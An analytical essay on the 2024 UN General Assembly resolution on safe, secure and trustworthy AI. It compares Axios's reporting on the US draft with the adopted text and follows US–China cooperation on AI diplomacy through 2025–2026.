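The United States soon had more success at the UN than the September 2023 report on deadlock had suggested. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI without a vote, and China co-sponsored it. Heath wrote about the effort twice, first when US diplomats sent out a draft in December and again when China signed up. In the second article, he wrote that China's move "hints at further cooperation on AI safety". The two governments cooperated for the rest of 2024, mostly on general statements, but by September 2025 Washington was rejecting global governance of AI outright.

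### The December draft

American diplomats circulated the draft resolution on Wednesday 13 December 2023. Heath obtained a copy and interviewed Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, for Axios. She told him the goal was to win over all 193 member states, which she called "crazily ambitious". Early supporters included Kenya, Chile and EU countries. Thomas-Greenfield had also spoken directly to China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, and was hopeful about China's support.

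Heath wrote that China's stance would be "a key tell", and that Beijing had an interest in access to AI across the Global South because it has many investments there. He cited no source for the second point, but it held up well, since China's own resolution seven months later was about access for developing countries.

US diplomats told Heath that they chose the General Assembly over the Security Council to involve countries beyond the major powers. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Associated Press much the same reason (Lederer, 2024, *The UN adopts a resolution*). No state has a veto in the Assembly, which was another advantage, though neither the diplomats nor Sullivan mentioned it.

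Thomas-Greenfield also said her team used AI to search UN proposals for wording that authoritarian governments had slipped in. She said dozens of people had been reading such documents "all night long", and AI could do the job in minutes. She was Heath's only source for how well this worked.

He ended by cautioning that the US was asking for everyone's support on AI when it had little support on anything else. That same week, most of the Assembly had voted for an immediate ceasefire in Gaza, leaving the US in a tiny minority.

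### How a draft becomes a resolution

A government that wants a resolution usually writes the first draft. According to the UN's *Action Phase*, part of a guide for students who simulate UN meetings, this government is the main sponsor and controls the text. Other delegations can suggest changes, but the sponsors decide which to accept. In the full Assembly, the sponsor normally negotiates before submitting the best version it can get. UN staff translate that version into six languages and circulate it. Other states can co-sponsor the resolution until it is adopted.

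The Assembly then either votes or adopts the text by consensus, which means that no state asks for a vote. Sponsors usually prefer consensus, which gives reluctant governments some power, since any one of them can prevent it by asking for a vote. The United States could have ignored China and Russia if it had needed only a majority, but it had to take their views into account to get a text that all 193 states would accept.

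The US negotiated for about three months, with more than 40 hours of sessions. A senior American official described "lots of heated conversations" with Russia, China and others, according to Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024). Although software flagged unwelcome wording from Russia, China and Cuba, the US evidently still accepted much of what they proposed. The official said, "We did generally include most of their suggested edits."

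The US submitted the draft resolution on 11 March with 54 other states. China was not among them, and it did not join a statement that the US and dozens of supporters issued on 14 March. By 20 March China had signed on to the resolution, joining "at the last minute" according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

### What changed between December and March

Heath quoted only a few phrases of the draft and paraphrased the rest, so readers have to rely partly on his summary to compare it with the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024).

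| Subject | Draft, as Heath described it | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Condemns misuse of AI that undermines peace and human rights | Recognises the risks of misuse, and calls on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law |
| Outside scrutiny | Governments "would be bound" to support a role for other groups, including third-party feedback on safety and security flaws | Encourages governments to develop rules with other groups, and to promote ways for users and third parties to report flaws and misuse |
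| Automated decisions | "human decision-making alternatives" for people whom a system harms | The same alternatives "where appropriate and relevant", as one of several examples of human oversight |
| Money | Encourages big tech companies and rich governments to fund AI in the Global South | Calls on all member states to help developing countries, including with finance and with technology "on mutually agreed terms" |
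| Global problems | Commits states to promote responsible AI for goals such as ending hunger | Resolves to promote safe AI that speeds progress on all 17 UN development goals |

The negotiators clearly softened the line on automated decisions. This is the most reliable comparison between the draft and the adopted text, because Heath quoted the draft directly. The line on misuse also looks weaker, since the word "condemn" does not appear in the adopted text. The passages on helping poorer countries, however, fill a paragraph with seven parts.

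The adopted resolution covers only AI "in the non-military domain". Heath did not report whether the December draft had this limit. He wrote that the draft's supporters wanted all countries to recommit to the UN's founding documents at a time when governments were already using AI in their militaries, so anyone who read only the December article might have expected the resolution to cover military AI.

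In his second article, for Axios on 21 March, Heath cited diplomats as saying that the US had accepted comments and tweaks from 120 countries. Defense One's *UN adopts resolution to keep AI 'safe, secure and trustworthy'* (2024) similarly reports that more than 120 countries made "thousands" of suggestions. The American negotiators can't have fitted them all into an eight-page resolution, so the number is better evidence of how widely they consulted than of how much each country changed the text.

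Heath gave two examples of changes that developing countries won: language on AI's threat to jobs, and recognition that fair access to AI depends on basics such as electricity and broadband. The first is clearly in the resolution, where the Assembly encouraged research into AI's effects on labour markets and support for workers who lose out, especially in the poorest countries. The second is only partly there, as the words "electricity" and "broadband" do not appear. The nearest passages call for better "digital infrastructure connectivity" and for help with "major structural impediments". Connectivity reasonably covers broadband, but a reader would have to guess that the impediments include a lack of power. Heath was probably repeating how diplomats explained the changes to him.

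### "Would be bound", a vote, and a first

Heath wrongly stated in December that governments "would be bound", and corrected this in March by noting that Assembly resolutions are not legally binding. The text is also mildly worded, with the Assembly mostly using the verbs "encourages" and "calls upon". *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, adds that the resolution creates no rules and starts no process towards a treaty.

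Heath's March article also contained an error. He expected a vote that Thursday and wrote that China's support guaranteed a large margin, but the UN General Assembly recorded the resolution as "Adopted without vote". It passed by consensus, which the UN tells students is not the same as unanimity, since a state can let a text pass and still have reservations. Russia, for example, did not object, but it is missing from the lists of co-sponsors. Lederer nevertheless wrote that adoption by consensus meant the text had the support of all 193 members, and others called it unanimous.

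The resolution did not need China's support to pass. The day before adoption, Defense One put the number of co-sponsors at about 97, already a bare majority of the UN's 193 member states. The names on the original draft and the UN's list of later sponsors bring the final total to 123, including the US. China's support was valuable because a country that has put its name to a text is very unlikely to demand a vote on it.

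Heath also called it the "first ever AI resolution voted on by the U.N. General Assembly". Most coverage called it the first on AI, but an earlier text complicates the claim. On 22 December 2023, nine days after the US circulated its draft, the Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), which raises concerns about artificial intelligence in weapons. Unlike the US resolution, it went to a vote, with 152 states in favour, 4 against and 11 abstaining. The US voted yes, Russia voted no and China abstained.

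So Heath's sentence is wrong if read literally. He presumably meant that the March resolution was the Assembly's first on AI as a general subject, which is a fair description.

### Did China's support lead to cooperation on safety?

The line about "further cooperation on AI safety" appeared under "Why it matters" and Heath cited no source, so the inference is his or Axios's. The claim, worded as "hints at", is modest and had some basis. The resolution encourages governments to support testing before release, the reporting of flaws by outsiders, protection against theft or tampering, and watermarks on AI-generated content. These all resemble actions in the G7 code of conduct, and China endorsed a looser version of them at the UN.

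On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first dialogue on AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese objected to US restrictions on it, and the two sides announced no agreement. The talks are weak evidence for Heath's inference in any case, because Biden and Xi had agreed to them in November 2023, before the US circulated its draft resolution. China's co-sponsorship therefore can't have led to them.

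On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution with American support, again by consensus. Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* that it had more than 140 sponsors. China's ambassador, by then Fu Cong, thanked the US for its "positive role" and said he looked forward to more cooperation. The US had returned China's support for its March resolution, which is the best evidence that the March deal was more than a one-off.

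But the draft was much more about access to AI than about safety. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) reproduces the text, which calls on richer countries to help poorer ones with training, infrastructure, finance and technology. The draft repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from the American text and calls on governments to weigh risks as well as benefits. It leaves out the American provisions on testing before release and reporting flaws, and it excludes military AI.

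Fu used the occasion to attack a US proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He thought it was at odds with the call in China's resolution for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The US resolution of March contains the same phrase, but there the Assembly only recognised a need for more collaboration towards such an environment. In July it called on the international community to provide one. The phrase looks like one of the Chinese edits that the US accepted, but the wording is the only evidence for that. Either way, the US had agreed to language that China could quote against US export and investment controls.

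Bloomberg's reading was less hopeful than Heath's. It saw the two resolutions as part of a contest in which each country wanted to write the rules for AI and portray the other as destabilising. The two readings are compatible. Each government could gain from looking like a responsible leader to developing countries, and it gave up very little by supporting the other's non-binding text.

The most substantial result came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House said the leaders' wider discussion of AI risks that day built on the Geneva talks and on the two countries' co-sponsorship of each other's resolutions. That statement gives Heath's inference some direct support, though the White House had an interest in making its diplomacy look productive.

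The nuclear statement was one sentence about military uses of AI, which both resolutions had deliberately left out. It had no means of verification, and the US had already adopted the same policy for its own weapons in 2022. It was still worth having, because China had not previously joined the US in stating that policy. But AI safety cooperation would ordinarily mean things like shared tests or a channel for reporting incidents, and Biden left office in January 2025 without an agreement with China on either.

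### Washington and Beijing since 2025

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration accused international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and promised to counter Chinese influence in them. On 24 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the US totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. The day before, however, Trump had told the General Assembly that the US would develop an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. The administration was evidently open to international work on specific dangers, as long as the US led it.

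This was a sharp change in tone but a smaller change in policy. Kratsios rejected central control, which the 2024 resolution had not proposed. Biden's diplomats had also opposed new UN institutions. On the eve of the resolution's adoption, an American official said that further UN work on AI would take place in two existing agencies, and the confidential paper of April 2024 made the same case. Thomas-Greenfield had spent three months seeking a broad agreement among all 193 states, but Trump's officials no longer considered such an agreement worth having for its own sake.

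China kept to the language it used in 2024, when Fu said the UN should play the central role in AI governance because it was "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". China has since also promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization. In 2026 the US was still interested in global standards under its own leadership, but at the Security Council that September Kratsios repeated his warning about global governance.
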